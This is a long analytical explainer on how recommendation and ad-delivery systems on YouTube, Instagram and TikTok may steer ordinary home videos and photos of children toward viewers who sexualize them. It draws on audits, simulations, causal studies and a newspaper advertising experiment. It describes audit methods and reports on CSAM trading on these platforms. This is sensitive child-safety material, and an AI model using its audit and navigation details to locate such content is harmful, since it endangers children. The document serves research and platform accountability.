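The biggest problem with the model is that other groups can be just as keen. Children love watching other children, often repeatedly. Suppose children receive 10% of the first showings and the sexualizing audience still receives 1%, and both groups engage 60% of the time. After three rounds, children receive about 90% of the showings and the sexualizing audience about 9%. The sexualizing audience's share can never rise much higher, because the loop multiplies both groups equally. The view count and engagement rate rise much as they do in the first example.

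Rewatching makes view counts even harder to interpret. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of recommendations using music-listening records. The most popular tracks gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came mainly from existing ones. A class of eight-year-olds replaying a friend's dance video could raise its view count in the same way.

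A platform could tell these explanations apart with data it already has:

- The number of separate accounts behind the views would show how much of the growth is replaying.
- A log of who received each round of showings, and who engaged, would show which group's share was growing.
- Engagement rates from randomly assigned showings would give the ratio a / b without the influence of earlier ranking.
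- The viewers' ages, and what else they watch, would help separate children from adults. Declared ages are unreliable and many children use a parent's account, so this evidence would leave some cases unclear.

### The viewer's feed narrows too

Each view also changes what the system predicts about the viewer. Explore can retrain its ranking models every hour, and one of its methods takes the posts a user has liked, saved or shared and fetches others with similar embeddings. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) describes this second loop in its simplest form. The more videos of one type a user watches, the more of that type YouTube recommends, and a user who follows the recommendations then watches even more of them. The odds formula also applies here, with types of video in place of groups of viewers, so if someone engages with one type more often than with the rest, that type's share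 of the feed grows.

The two loops strengthen each other. As a viewer watches more videos of children, the system can identify similar viewers more reliably, so it can find an audience for the next new video more quickly.

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues measured how TikTok narrows a feed, using automated accounts that acted interested in gaming, food or both. When a video matched its interest, an account rewatched it, liked it and followed its creator. TikTok began showing noticeably more matching videos after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Over the whole run, 67% of the videos shown to gaming accounts matched, as did 52% of those shown to food accounts. As the share of matching videos rose, the accounts saw fewer new hashtags, and the videos tended to have fewer likes. If the same holds for someone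 with a sexual interest in children, a narrower feed would show them more of the obscure videos that families post for friends.

Even in these feeds, a third to a half of the videos were unrelated to the account's interest. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) examined TikTok's recommendations to 220 real users and estimated that a little over half the videos followed interests they had already shown. Real people send weaker signals than an account that likes and follows everything on one subject. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier tests of the app are hard to reproduce and that their results go out of date quickly, so the figures of 66 and 140 videos may no longer hold.

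### Evidence from theory and experiments

Researchers worked out much of the theory before short video dominated social media. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied when repeated recommendation drives a user's interest to an extreme. They call a system degenerate if the user's interests can move without limit from where they started. In their simulation, a recommender shows a user five of 100 items at a time. For some items, clicking raises the user's interest and ignoring the item lowers it. Within 5,000 steps, every recommender except one that chose at random had narrowed both its selection and the user's strongest interests to about five items, and recommenders with perfect knowledge of the user did so fastest.

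Jiang and colleagues distinguish between a feed that narrows because the system selects from what a person already likes and one that narrows because exposure changes what the person likes. The simulation assumes the second effect, so it provides no evidence that watching recommended videos strengthens a sexual interest in children. The loops described in this section require only that the system select from what the person already likes.

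Jiang and colleagues propose continuous random exploration and a steady supply of new items, which keeps any single item from being recommended indefinitely. Large video platforms have the new items, but a constant stream of new home videos limits only how often someone sees the same child, and the feed can still be full of children. When Jiang and colleagues added a little randomness to a recommender with perfect knowledge, the user's interests became extreme faster, because random choices uncovered items that reinforced interest more strongly. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the process.

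Later simulations suggest that minorities deserve particular attention. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), repeated rounds of recommendation amplified existing bias, and more strongly for women, the smaller group in the data. Barlacchi and colleagues improved on older designs by retraining eight recommenders every month on the choices of simulated shoppers and music listeners. With all eight, the variety in each user's choices fell over time, while demand grew more concentrated on popular items, but at a slowing rate. Variety fell no matter how often the simulated users followed recommendations, so the recommenders may not have caused all of the decline. The method that brought obscure music new listeners was based on counting shared users, and a home video could reach strangers the same way.

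Field experiments provide the best evidence that such loops operate on real platforms. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to sleep, for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement remained higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. The campaign generated responses that the system would otherwise never have collected, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos. By the same logic, if a few videos of children reach someone by chance, that person's responses could reveal an interest the system had not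 yet detected.

A different boost had the opposite result on YouTube Music. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the scores of new releases on the app's home page sharply increased how often they were shown, but showings returned to normal within days. The ranking model retrains continuously on the last four weeks of data, and the new data showed that listeners were not playing the boosted music often enough to justify the exposure. Other rules that demote items people see but ignore took effect even faster. Boosting the items whose predicted scores were least certain worked better, raising engagement with releases on their first day by 7.75%.

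The difference between the two campaigns fits the odds formula. Extra exposure faded unless people responded better than the recommender had predicted. If a platform tried a home video on a broad audience, most strangers would scroll past, and the system would soon stop showing it to people like them. It would tend to keep showing the video to people like those who watched to the end, whether those viewers were children, relatives or people with a sexual interest in children.

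## What outside tests found on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok

Only a platform can see who watched a home video to the end, so outside researchers have had to look for the pattern indirectly. Some have followed a platform's recommendations from page to page and mapped the links. Others have opened test accounts to record what the recommender serves them. Researchers using each method have found videos of children alongside sexual material on some of the largest video platforms. It is harder to say how common this is, or how much of the viewing would happen without a recommender. The best evidence on the second question comes from research on politics.

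### YouTube in 2019

Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch set out to map Brazilian YouTube, with a particular interest in politics. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch explain that the team began with 451 channels, a mix of political channels, conspiracy channels and the 250 most popular ones. The team then added the channels that the owners of these 451 promoted, which brought the list to 1,851. Finally, it followed YouTube's "related channels" suggestions for five rounds, each time collecting the suggestions for the channels it had just added, which produced a network of 12,341 channels.

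The team used network software to sort these channels into communities by their links, and one community consisted of sexually suggestive channels. The team then took the most viewed videos from about 50 channels in that community, collected YouTube's top 20 recommendations for each video and sorted the results again. One of the resulting groups consisted mostly of channels with videos of small children.

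The team had not used any videos of children as starting points. YouTube's recommendations may have led from sexual videos of adults to home videos of children because the same people watched both. But a model that analyses images or titles might also have connected them, and the map cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

In another of the researchers' tests, according to The New York Times, a server opened a video, followed YouTube's top recommendations, and repeated this thousands of times. When it started from sexual videos, the recommendations in many cases placed more and more emphasis on youth, then switched abruptly to a long run of videos of children, mainly from Latin America and Eastern Europe.

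Kaiser and Rauchfleisch counted the steps between each channel on the map and the cluster of children's videos. A path to the cluster existed from more than half of the channels, but most were more than ten steps away. If a viewer picks at random from 20 recommendations at each step, and only one of the 20 leads closer, the chance of picking correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 20¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Real networks offer more than one route, so the true odds are better, but a path can exist on a map without anybody taking it. The distance was much shorter for someone who already watched sexual videos near the cluster.

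A map of this kind records which channels and videos YouTube connected but contains no data on viewers, and YouTube said that people rarely clicked on channel recommendations. The view counts were the only sign of an audience. On channels that seemed to belong to a parent or a child, most of the videos the researchers inspected had three or four views, but one had more than 250,000. The only difference they mention between that video and the others would matter to hardly anyone except viewers who sexualize children.

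The Brazilian pool video followed a similar course. A ten-year-old girl and her friend had uploaded it themselves. Within days it had thousands of views, and it went on to reach 400,000. (MIT Technology Review put the whole rise within a few days, but the Times was vaguer about the timing.)

The normal variation in views within a channel helps show how unusual such jumps are. For *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, Wei, Yang and Chen (2026) collected 5,051 videos from 79 family and child-influencer channels on YouTube. In their model of the child-centred channels, differences between channels account for about 74% of the variation in views, measured on a logarithmic scale. The remaining variation implies that a typical video's views are within a factor of about three of its channel's average, whereas a rise from four views to 250,000 is a factor of more than 60,000.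 The comparison is rough, because these were mostly established channels with steady audiences and Kaiser and Rauchfleisch chose their example because it was extreme, but a family's usual circle cannot have produced 250,000 views.

View counts don't show how viewers reached a video. Recommendations are the obvious explanation, since YouTube says they drive 70% of all views on the site, but people also share links, as paedophiles did in YouTube's comment sections. Wei and colleagues had far more data but still had to use views as a stand-in for reach, because outsiders cannot observe how often YouTube recommends a video.

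Nobody can reproduce the 2019 map because YouTube removed the related-channels feature while the Times was asking for comment. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch write that they would not have described their method so openly if others could still have used it.

### Instagram in 2023

Wall Street Journal reporters noticed that many adult men followed young athletes and influencers on Instagram, and that many of the followers had also shown an interest in sexual content. The reporters registered test accounts as adults on newly bought devices, presumably so that earlier browsing would not affect the results, and recorded what Instagram's Reels feed recommended.

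In the first stage, the accounts followed only the young athletes and influencers. According to the Journal's report, as carried by Fox Business, Instagram began to show the accounts sexual videos of adults and suggestive footage of children, with advertisements for well-known brands between them. In the second stage, the accounts also followed some of the people who followed those children. The recommendations got worse, mixing adult pornography with videos that sexualized children.

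Between the stages, the reporters added information about people rather than about videos. If following certain adults changes which videos an account receives, the system is probably inferring the account's taste from those adults' tastes, as collaborative filtering would. The evidence would be stronger if the Journal had kept some accounts at the first stage for comparison, because by the second stage the accounts were also older and had received more videos, and either could have changed the recommendations.

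The first-stage accounts were closer to those of ordinary viewers. A coach or an aunt might follow several young gymnasts, though rarely only them. The second-stage accounts were made to look like members of a sexualizing audience, so they are better evidence of what Instagram served to that audience.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection separately ran similar tests and got similar results. Its recommendations also included clothed children whom the Centre recognised from confirmed abuse images. The Journal told Meta about its findings in August 2023, and in the following months both organisations still received feeds that mixed young children with adult sexual content. Two sets of tests over several months make a one-off glitch unlikely, but neither organisation reported results from comparison accounts.

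Meta replied, in the Journal's paraphrase, that the tests produced a manufactured experience that does not represent what billions of users see. This is a fair point about typical users, because the reporters chose whom the accounts followed, and the Journal published examples rather than the share of recommendations that were sexual. But Meta did not address what Instagram shows to adults who have a sexual interest in children. If one in 100,000 of a billion users had a feed like those of the second-stage accounts, that would be 10,000 people, and averages across all users would barely change.

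Current and former employees told the Journal that Meta knew Instagram's algorithms tended to gather content sexualizing children from across the platform. Meta's spokespeople said that inappropriate content is rare on Instagram and that the company removes or demotes four million suspected violations a month. That figure covers videos suspected of breaking a rule, so it has little bearing on how Instagram distributes videos that break none.

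### TikTok in 2025 and 2026

The latest tests found much worse material but reveal less about ordinary videos. *TikTok* (2026), part of an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, describes what the platform showed one account after 35 days. The main feed showed many accounts selling CSAM, and TikTok suggested following such accounts and joining live streams by young girls. Sellers the account had never interacted with also began to follow it, which Maldita.es takes as a sign that TikTok was recommending the account to them.

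The investigation ran from 11 September to 15 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Una investigación española detecta mil vídeos de abuso infantil en TikTok* (2026). The team identified 1,183 explicit videos with 48 million views in total. *Tiktok bajo la lupa* (la diaria, 2026) reports that in one test, abuse material appeared in 17 of 20 logins. All 20 logins were to one account with one history, so they cannot show how often other users receive such material. TikTok responded on 20 November that its preliminary review had found no evidence of large volumes of CSAM escaping detection, according to Bellio's *Child Safety Enters Election Debate in Spain as TikTok Faces Scrutiny* (2026).

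Maldita.es began this test with a search, and the account then interacted with sellers and their videos, so TikTok had strong evidence of what the account was looking for. The test shows that the recommender kept serving an account that explicitly sought illegal material. This is a serious failure, but a different one from recommending a family's video to people with a sexual interest in children. The part of the test most relevant to ordinary videos is a themed tab that TikTok assembles from a user's interests. Three of the four videos Maldita.es saw there were of girls, and nothing in its description suggests that those three were illegal.

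The team first came across the subject by chance in December 2025, when the feed of a TikTok account it was using to investigate online scams began to include AI-generated videos that sexualized minors, a team member told Expansión (*TikTok e Instagram fallan en su moderación*).

A writer for the British magazine Prospect had a similar experience in 2026 while looking into teenage video trends. After the writer had spent three days scrolling through videos on another subject, TikTok recommended a clip of what looked like a father and son playing at home. The clip could have passed for an ordinary family video, but people in the comments were offering to trade CSAM. The writer found 176 accounts that served this trade. Together they had more than two million followers, though some people followed several of the accounts. After about two weeks, the recommendations shifted from AI-generated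 videos to videos of real children. By then the writer had visited many of the accounts, which may have influenced what TikTok recommended.

Prospect's clip shows how an innocent video can become a meeting point once a stranger reposts it. But both investigations went on to examine accounts that traded in explicit material, so neither can show how TikTok distributes a family's own upload when no trader is involved.

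### From examples to rates

One test account can prove that a platform serves certain material, but to measure how often it does, researchers need many accounts that behave like real users and a count of everything those accounts receive. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this for material involving minors. Zhou and colleagues simulated teenagers on the Chinese video platforms Douyin and Kwai. Some accounts had no history, and others had liked 10 to 20 common videos and followed a few dozen typical creators. Over six months, the researchers collected 186,727 videos and used an AI model to identify potentially harmful ones. The model flagged 6.11%, and just over half of these fell into the category of child sexual exploitation imagery.

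The true rate may be considerably lower than 6.11%. In testing, the model wrongly flagged 3.43% of harmless videos, which adds up when most videos are harmless. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 videos in the feeds were harmful. Based on the published accuracy figures, the model would correctly flag about 28 of them and wrongly flag about 33 of the other 970, for a total of 61, or 6.1%. So if the 6.11% is the model's raw output, a true rate of about 3% would explain it. Even 3% would be a lot for accounts that hadn't asked for harmful videos. But the figure covers rule-breaking videos in teenagers' feeds, so it can't be used to estimate how often adults are shown ordinary videos of children.

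A rate also needs a baseline. The TikTok audit by Baumann and colleagues, which measured how quickly feeds filled with gaming and food videos, used two. One was the share of matching videos an account received before its feed began to change. The other was the share that accounts with a different interest received, such as gaming videos in the feeds of food accounts. The Journal reported neither baseline for its Instagram accounts.

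Results from one subject may not apply to another. *PersonaAct*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), trained simulated users on the behaviour of real ones and found that their short-video feeds narrowed considerably over time. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) ran 68 accounts with opinions on topics such as vaccines, climate change and US politics. TikTok tended to move them towards popular, safe topics, and on US politics it gradually showed them more videos from the side they opposed. A platform can evidently treat some interests differently from others, so how quickly TikTok detects an interest in computer games is a poor guide to how it handles a sexual interest in children.

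Results from test accounts can also be misleading. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments and then requested TikTok's data on their accounts. The data suggested that the recommender had sometimes not used the accounts' likes and follows. On TikTok's website, following someone did not seem to work even for real users. Changing only how the outcome was measured could produce completely different findings.

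These problems weaken a reassuring result more than an alarming one. A test account may receive nothing objectionable only because the platform failed to register its behaviour. But if the feed fills with sexualized children, the platform did recommend that content, even if the reporters are wrong about which of their actions caused it.

### How much the recommender adds to demand

After the 2019 findings, YouTube denied that it has a "rabbit hole". Jennifer O'Connor, then its product director for trust and safety, told the Times it was not clear that the recommender takes viewers in one direction or another. People with a sexual interest in children look for videos of children, and some would find them without the recommender, so its effect is the difference between what these viewers watch and what they would have watched without it.

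*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why counting clicks does not measure how much traffic a recommender causes. If a shopper visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, the click counts towards the recommender's traffic even if the shopper would have searched for a hat anyway. YouTube's figure of 70% has the same limitation, since it includes every view that followed a recommendation, even if the viewer would have found the video another way.

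Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found a way to estimate the difference for political videos. From a large panel of American YouTube users they selected 125 viewing histories, many of them heavy in far-right content. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then continued with the videos the real person had watched next. The other three let YouTube decide, by taking the top suggestion in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the home page. The researchers scored how partisan the videos were and calculated

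preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

The result was positive for all three types of recommendation, meaning that people went further by themselves than YouTube was pushing them. The gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of far-right videos. When an account switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few remained on the home page.

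For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) instead observed real people, 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension in 2020. The extension recorded which YouTube videos they watched and which ones the site recommended. The researchers defined a "rabbit hole" by four conditions, applied in sequence. "Alternative" channels here are ones that present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

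| Condition added at each step | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to the channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most of the audience had sought these channels out. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for about 85% of views of extremist videos, and roughly half of all views came through links from outside YouTube. Chen and colleagues regard their count of rabbit holes as a lower bound and note that even a low rate means many cases among YouTube's users.

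These findings seem to contradict earlier audits in which automated accounts followed YouTube's recommendations and received increasingly extreme videos. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) shows how both can be true. The study simulated 600 users, 600 items and a recommender that compares users by cosine similarity. When a simulated user started with one far-right item and clicked at random, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users chose according to their own tastes, they never consumed more extreme content than they would have picked from the full catalogue. Most people ignore niche material, and the recommender then offers them less of it.

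*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) found a similar result in tests on films and fan fiction that carry content warnings. Compared with each user's own history, personalized recommenders increased the share of items with a warning less than recommending popular or random items did, and often lowered it.

### Why videos of children may differ from politics

The evidence from politics makes it seem less likely that recommendations turn large numbers of uninterested viewers into consumers of sexualized videos of children. It is much less reassuring about viewers who already have the interest. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say that a recommender amplifies a topic if it leads people to consume more of it than their own preferences would, so a system that gives viewers who sexualize children exactly what they want amplifies nothing. That definition makes sense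 for radicalization, where the worry is that the viewer changes, but a child in a home video can be harmed by viewers who have not changed.

The browser extension data shows that a recommender can offer many similar videos to people who are already interested. Alternative channels made up 3% of the videos that participants watched, and few people arrived at them from elsewhere. But beside a video from an alternative channel, nearly 48% of YouTube's recommendations led to another such channel. The 2019 map has a similar structure, with a cluster of channels that was remote from most others and densely connected inside.

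Political channels also have names, subscribers and supporters who post links, while a home video with four views usually has none of these. A determined viewer could find some videos of children without recommendations, but would be unlikely to find one with so few views.

A recommender can change which children are exposed to viewers with a sexual interest in them, even if it doesn't change how much those viewers watch. Suppose 1,000 such viewers each watch 50 videos of children a month, with or without recommendations. A study of these viewers would correctly find that the recommender had no effect on how much they watch. Without it, they might share links to the same 100 videos, each of which would get 500 views from the group. Recommendations tailored to each viewer might spread the same 50,000 views over 5,000 videos, at ten views each. The children in the first 100 videos would be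 better off, but those in the other 4,900 would be seen by viewers who would otherwise never have found them. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured how the views are actually distributed.

Recommendations might also raise demand. Lianna McDonald, who directs the Canadian centre, told the Journal that recommendation algorithms had repeatedly led users to discover communities devoted to exploiting children and then drawn them further in. Such material can reach people who are not looking for it, as Prospect and Maldita.es describe. In the Chinese audit, harmful recommendations rose by half within a day after accounts merely viewed the comments on harmful videos, which hints that curiosity alone can lead to more of them. None of this shows how many people keep watching, and the political studies suggest that most would scroll past.

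An experiment like the one by Hosseinmardi and colleagues would be hard to run on this subject. It would need the viewing histories of people with a sexual interest in children, and automated accounts that replayed those histories would add to the videos' views and co-engagement data. It would also still describe the viewer's feed, whereas a researcher who wants to know who receives a particular child's video has to start from the video. Platforms rarely tell uploaders much about their viewers, but they tell advertisers more. The New York Times' *On Instagram a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex* (2024) used the information available to advertisers.

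## What the advertising experiment measured

A maker of children's jewellery contacted The New York Times about an Instagram advertising campaign. She had promoted photos of a five-year-old girl wearing one of her charms to users interested in parenting, children and ballet. Meta estimated that these topics appealed mostly to women, but Instagram's report on the campaign showed that almost everyone who saw the ads was an adult man. *On Instagram, a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex With a 5-Year-Old* (Keller and Valentino-DeVries, 2024) describes the test that the newspaper's two reporters then ran.

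The reporters opened two Instagram accounts and paid to promote the same photos without any text. Other ads showed the clothing and jewellery without the girl, or with a black box hiding her. The reporters aimed all of the ads at people interested in topics such as childhood, dance and cheerleading. One group of tests produced these averages:

| | Men | Women | Men for each woman |
|---|---|---|---|
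| Meta's estimate of the potential audience | 32% | 68% | 0.5 |
| Audience for the product alone | 64% | 33% | 1.9 |
| Audience for the product with the girl | 95% | 4% | 24 |

The percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding and gaps in Instagram's data. Across all the ads, about 80% of the audience was male.

The advertising experiment comes closest to a controlled experiment on how a platform distributes innocent pictures of a child, because the same product appeared with and without the girl. The Wall Street Journal's test of Instagram had no such comparison.

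### How Instagram chooses who sees an ad

Choosing an audience by topic only determines who is eligible to see an ad. The rest happens in five steps:

1. The advertiser uploads the ad, sets a budget and picks a goal, such as sales, clicks or engagement. In Meta's *Bidding overview*, the goal "post engagement" covers most things a person can do with an ad, including liking it, commenting on it and sharing it.
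2. Meta checks the ad against its rules.
3. Whenever an eligible user is browsing and there is room for an ad, the system holds an auction among all the ads that could go there. It usually bids on the advertiser's behalf and spreads the budget over the campaign.
4. The ad with the highest "total value" wins and appears on the screen.
5. The system records what the user does, and the models learn from it.

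Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, give the formula for total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is a machine-learning model's estimate of the probability that a particular user will do what the advertiser is paying for. Feed ranking uses predicted likes and comments in much the same way. Ad quality is a separate score that is lower for scams, clickbait and poor images.

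If an advertiser bids $1 per response, showing the ad to a user with a 1% chance of responding is worth 1 cent, and showing it to a user with a 2% chance is worth 2 cents. Winning the auction also depends on what other advertisers will pay to reach the same user.

### Why men can be cheaper to reach

Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs 2 cents to show an ad to a woman and 0.8 cents to show it to a man, and that men are twice as likely to respond.

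| What $10 buys | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 500 | 1,250 |
| Response rate | 1% | 2% |
| Responses | 5 | 25 |
| Cost per response | $2.00 | $0.40 |

Men produce five times as many responses as women for the same money. A factor of 2.5 comes from the lower price of reaching men and a factor of 2 from their higher response rate. If men responded at the same 1% rate as women, $10 would still buy 12.5 responses from men and 5 from women, so a system that minimises the cost per response would favour men even though they were no more interested.

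There is good evidence that advertisers pay more to reach women. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and aimed it equally at men and women. The ad was shown to men over 20% more often, although women who saw it were more likely to click on it (0.167% against 0.131%). The advertiser paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes, but this doesn't rule out a price difference. It had set the same maximum bid for both, so it would have lost many of the more expensive auctions for women, and the average leaves those out. The bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers were higher for women, and Tucker is quoted in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* as saying that "female eyeballs are more expensive." Lambrecht and Tucker point to research suggesting that women control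 much of household spending, and data from an online retailer showed that women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to buy something.

An advertiser's budget alone can also change who sees an ad. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran identical Facebook ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budget and under 45% men at the highest, presumably because ads with larger budgets could win more of the auctions to reach women.

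Price can therefore explain why the product photos reached more men than Meta's estimate suggested, but it may not explain the whole move from 32% to 64%. The number of men for each woman nearly quadrupled, and the effect in both of these studies was much smaller. Men may also respond more to some ads, whatever the price. *Into the Unknown* (2026) followed an agency's campaigns for 31 weeks and found that the one maximizing clicks consistently went more to men, who also clicked more often. A campaign maximizing conversions, such as purchases or sign-ups, had no consistent skew. The audit could not isolate the cause.

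Photos of children's clothes and jewellery may also attract some of the sexualizing audience even when no child is in them. In that case, 64% is too high for a neutral baseline, and the comparison understates the effect of the girl's picture.

### What the girl's picture added

Women cost the same to reach whichever photo an ad uses, so price alone cannot explain why the share of men rose from 64% to 95%. The version with the girl must have changed the predicted responses, the quality score or both. The number of men for each woman rose from 1.9 to 24, about twelvefold. This figure is sensitive to rounding, because 4% women could mean anything from 3.5% to 4.5%. Allowing for rounding in all four percentages, the increase was between about eleven and fourteen times.

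A modest difference in predicted response can produce a large difference in audience, so the experiment does not show that men were twelve times as interested in the girl as in the product. In the invented example, each showing to a man costs 0.8 cents. An ad bidding $1 per response loses every auction for men if their predicted response rate is 0.7%, because a showing is then worth only 0.7 cents, but wins every one at 0.9%. Real prices vary between auctions, so the change is more gradual, but the effect on the audience can still be large. Women's share can also fall even if women like the photo just as much, because money spent on showings to men is no longer available for showings to women.

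Meta called the test a "manufactured experience" that did not account for many of the factors that determine who sees an ad. The company accepted that advertisers compete harder for women. It said the low quality of the Times's ads, which had images but no text and came from new accounts, had contributed to the large share of men. It also said its audience tool estimates only who is eligible to see an ad, not who will see it.

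Low quality could plausibly shift an ad's audience away from women. The formula adds an ad's quality score, so a low score takes the same amount off the ad's value in every auction, and an ad that was barely winning the expensive auctions for women would start to lose them. But low quality does not explain why the ads with the child went to more men than the ads without her, as Piotr Sapiezynski, a research scientist at Northeastern University who tests online algorithms, told Keller and Valentino-DeVries. Both versions lacked text and came from new accounts. Meta could still be right if its system scored the photos of the girl much lower than the photos of the product, but the company did not say that it did.

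The objection about eligibility affects only the first row of the table, because the comparison between the two versions of the Times's ad doesn't use Meta's estimate. Such estimates can be wrong. When *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) uploaded lists with equal numbers of men and women, the accounts that Meta matched to them were about 45% male and 55% female.

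Meta's complaint about limited data is more convincing. The Times published averages but not the number of ads, how often they were shown or their budgets. Kaplan and colleagues, by comparison, used 100 different pictures and launched the ads in each experiment at the same time, from the same account and with the same budget. If the Times's ads ran on different days or with different budgets, that could explain some of the gap. It is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because a fiftyfold difference in budget changed the share of men by only about ten percentage points or somewhat more in the experiment by Ali and colleagues. The larger problem is that the test used photos of one child, so it cannot establish what happens to pictures of children in general.

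### How an image alone can steer an ad

Academic work on ad delivery makes the result easier to believe. Ali and colleagues aimed an ad about bodybuilding and an ad about cosmetics at the same kind of audience. The people who saw the first were over 75% men, and those who saw the second were over 90% women. To find out which part of the ad caused the skew, they started with ads that contained only a link and added the other parts back. Headlines and text made little difference, but adding the picture restored the full skew.

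The researchers also swapped the pictures on ads that had been running for six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women in the audience had reversed, although both were clicking about as often as before. The system had apparently reclassified the ads based on the new pictures rather than on people's responses.

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues took pictures that would stereotypically appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the ads could go to anyone in the United States, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% men for the invisible "female" ones, much like the visible versions. Users could not have been reacting to a difference they couldn't see, so software must have been analyzing the image files and predicting who would be interested.

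Smaller changes to a picture can also affect who sees an ad. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) reports on 24 Instagram ads that used cropped and uncropped versions of the same images. The uncropped versions reached audiences that were 80% to 84% women, and the cropped ones 39% to 53%. Cropping raised the ratio of men to women by a factor of about four for one set of images and almost nine for the other. A twelvefold change from adding a person to a photo is large, but consistent with these results.

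Kaplan and colleagues ran otherwise identical Facebook ads with stock photos of people of different ages. Women made up 59% of the audience for ads showing children, a larger share than for any other age group pictured. Ads showing teenage girls, however, went mostly to men (57%), and men over 55 received a disproportionate number of ads showing younger women. The pattern was similar when the researchers repeated the test with computer-generated faces, which let them change a person's apparent age and keep the rest of the picture much the same.

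Several differences between the two tests could explain why the Times's ads went to men. Kaplan and colleagues used pictures cropped to the face, with text from an advertisement for a university course, and optimized for clicks on a link about careers. They also aimed the ads at a balanced list of voters rather than at people interested in dance or cheerleading. No published experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The most likely explanation is that the model responded to a resemblance between the Times's photos and others that men had engaged with, rather than to the presence of a child.

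Dean Eckles, a former Facebook data scientist who is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Times that image classification tools compare a new picture with those already on the platform and find the users who showed an interest in similar ones. Content features are especially helpful with new ads and new advertisers, according to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), much as they are with new videos. The Times's accounts had no history, so the system had to rely mostly on the photos.

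### Who the men were

A few hours after the first ad appeared, a man sent a message and phoned. Police had arrested him in 2015 over an alleged attempt to arrange sex with two girls. Dozens of users responded to the ads, some with sexual messages about the girl. Among those who sent messages, liked the photos or left comments, the reporters identified four convicted sex offenders and five other men with arrest records for crimes against children. Because the accounts were new, these men had almost certainly found them through the ads. Their approaches therefore very probably began with the platform's choice of audience, a link that is usually impossible to establish.

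This does not mean that 95% of the audience had a sexual interest in children. At the 2% response rate of the invented example, 1,225 of 1,250 showings to men would get no response, and scrolling past a picture reveals very little about a man. The evidence about those who did respond is mixed. About three dozen followed child influencers whose accounts the Times had studied earlier, and nearly 100 followed accounts that featured or advertised adult pornography. Some said they had responded out of concern. One man on parole, whose feed consisted mainly of scantily clad or nude adults, told the reporters he was surprised to see a five-year-old in it.

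His case suggests how a small audience that sexualizes children could cause an ad to be shown to a much larger one. If some men who follow pornographic accounts also respond eagerly to pictures of young girls, a model may raise its estimate of how likely all followers of such accounts are to respond. Most of the men who then receive the ad would have no interest in the child. The Times's data cannot show how many of the men reached had such an interest and how many did not, and Meta has not published a breakdown.

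### From paid ads to ordinary posts

The Free Press Journal reports that in 2026 the BBC found about 30 different ads promoting CSAM on an Instagram test account in India. Those ads broke Meta's rules, whereas the jeweller's photos, like a family's holiday video, contained nothing for a reviewer to reject.

Unlike with an ad, nobody bids for an ordinary post's viewers, so the higher price of reaching women has no direct counterpart in a feed. But a feed does predict who will engage, and the ad system's version of that prediction probably explains the rise from 64% to 95%. Eckles told the Times that there are "huge similarities between the models" that deliver ads and those that recommend posts.

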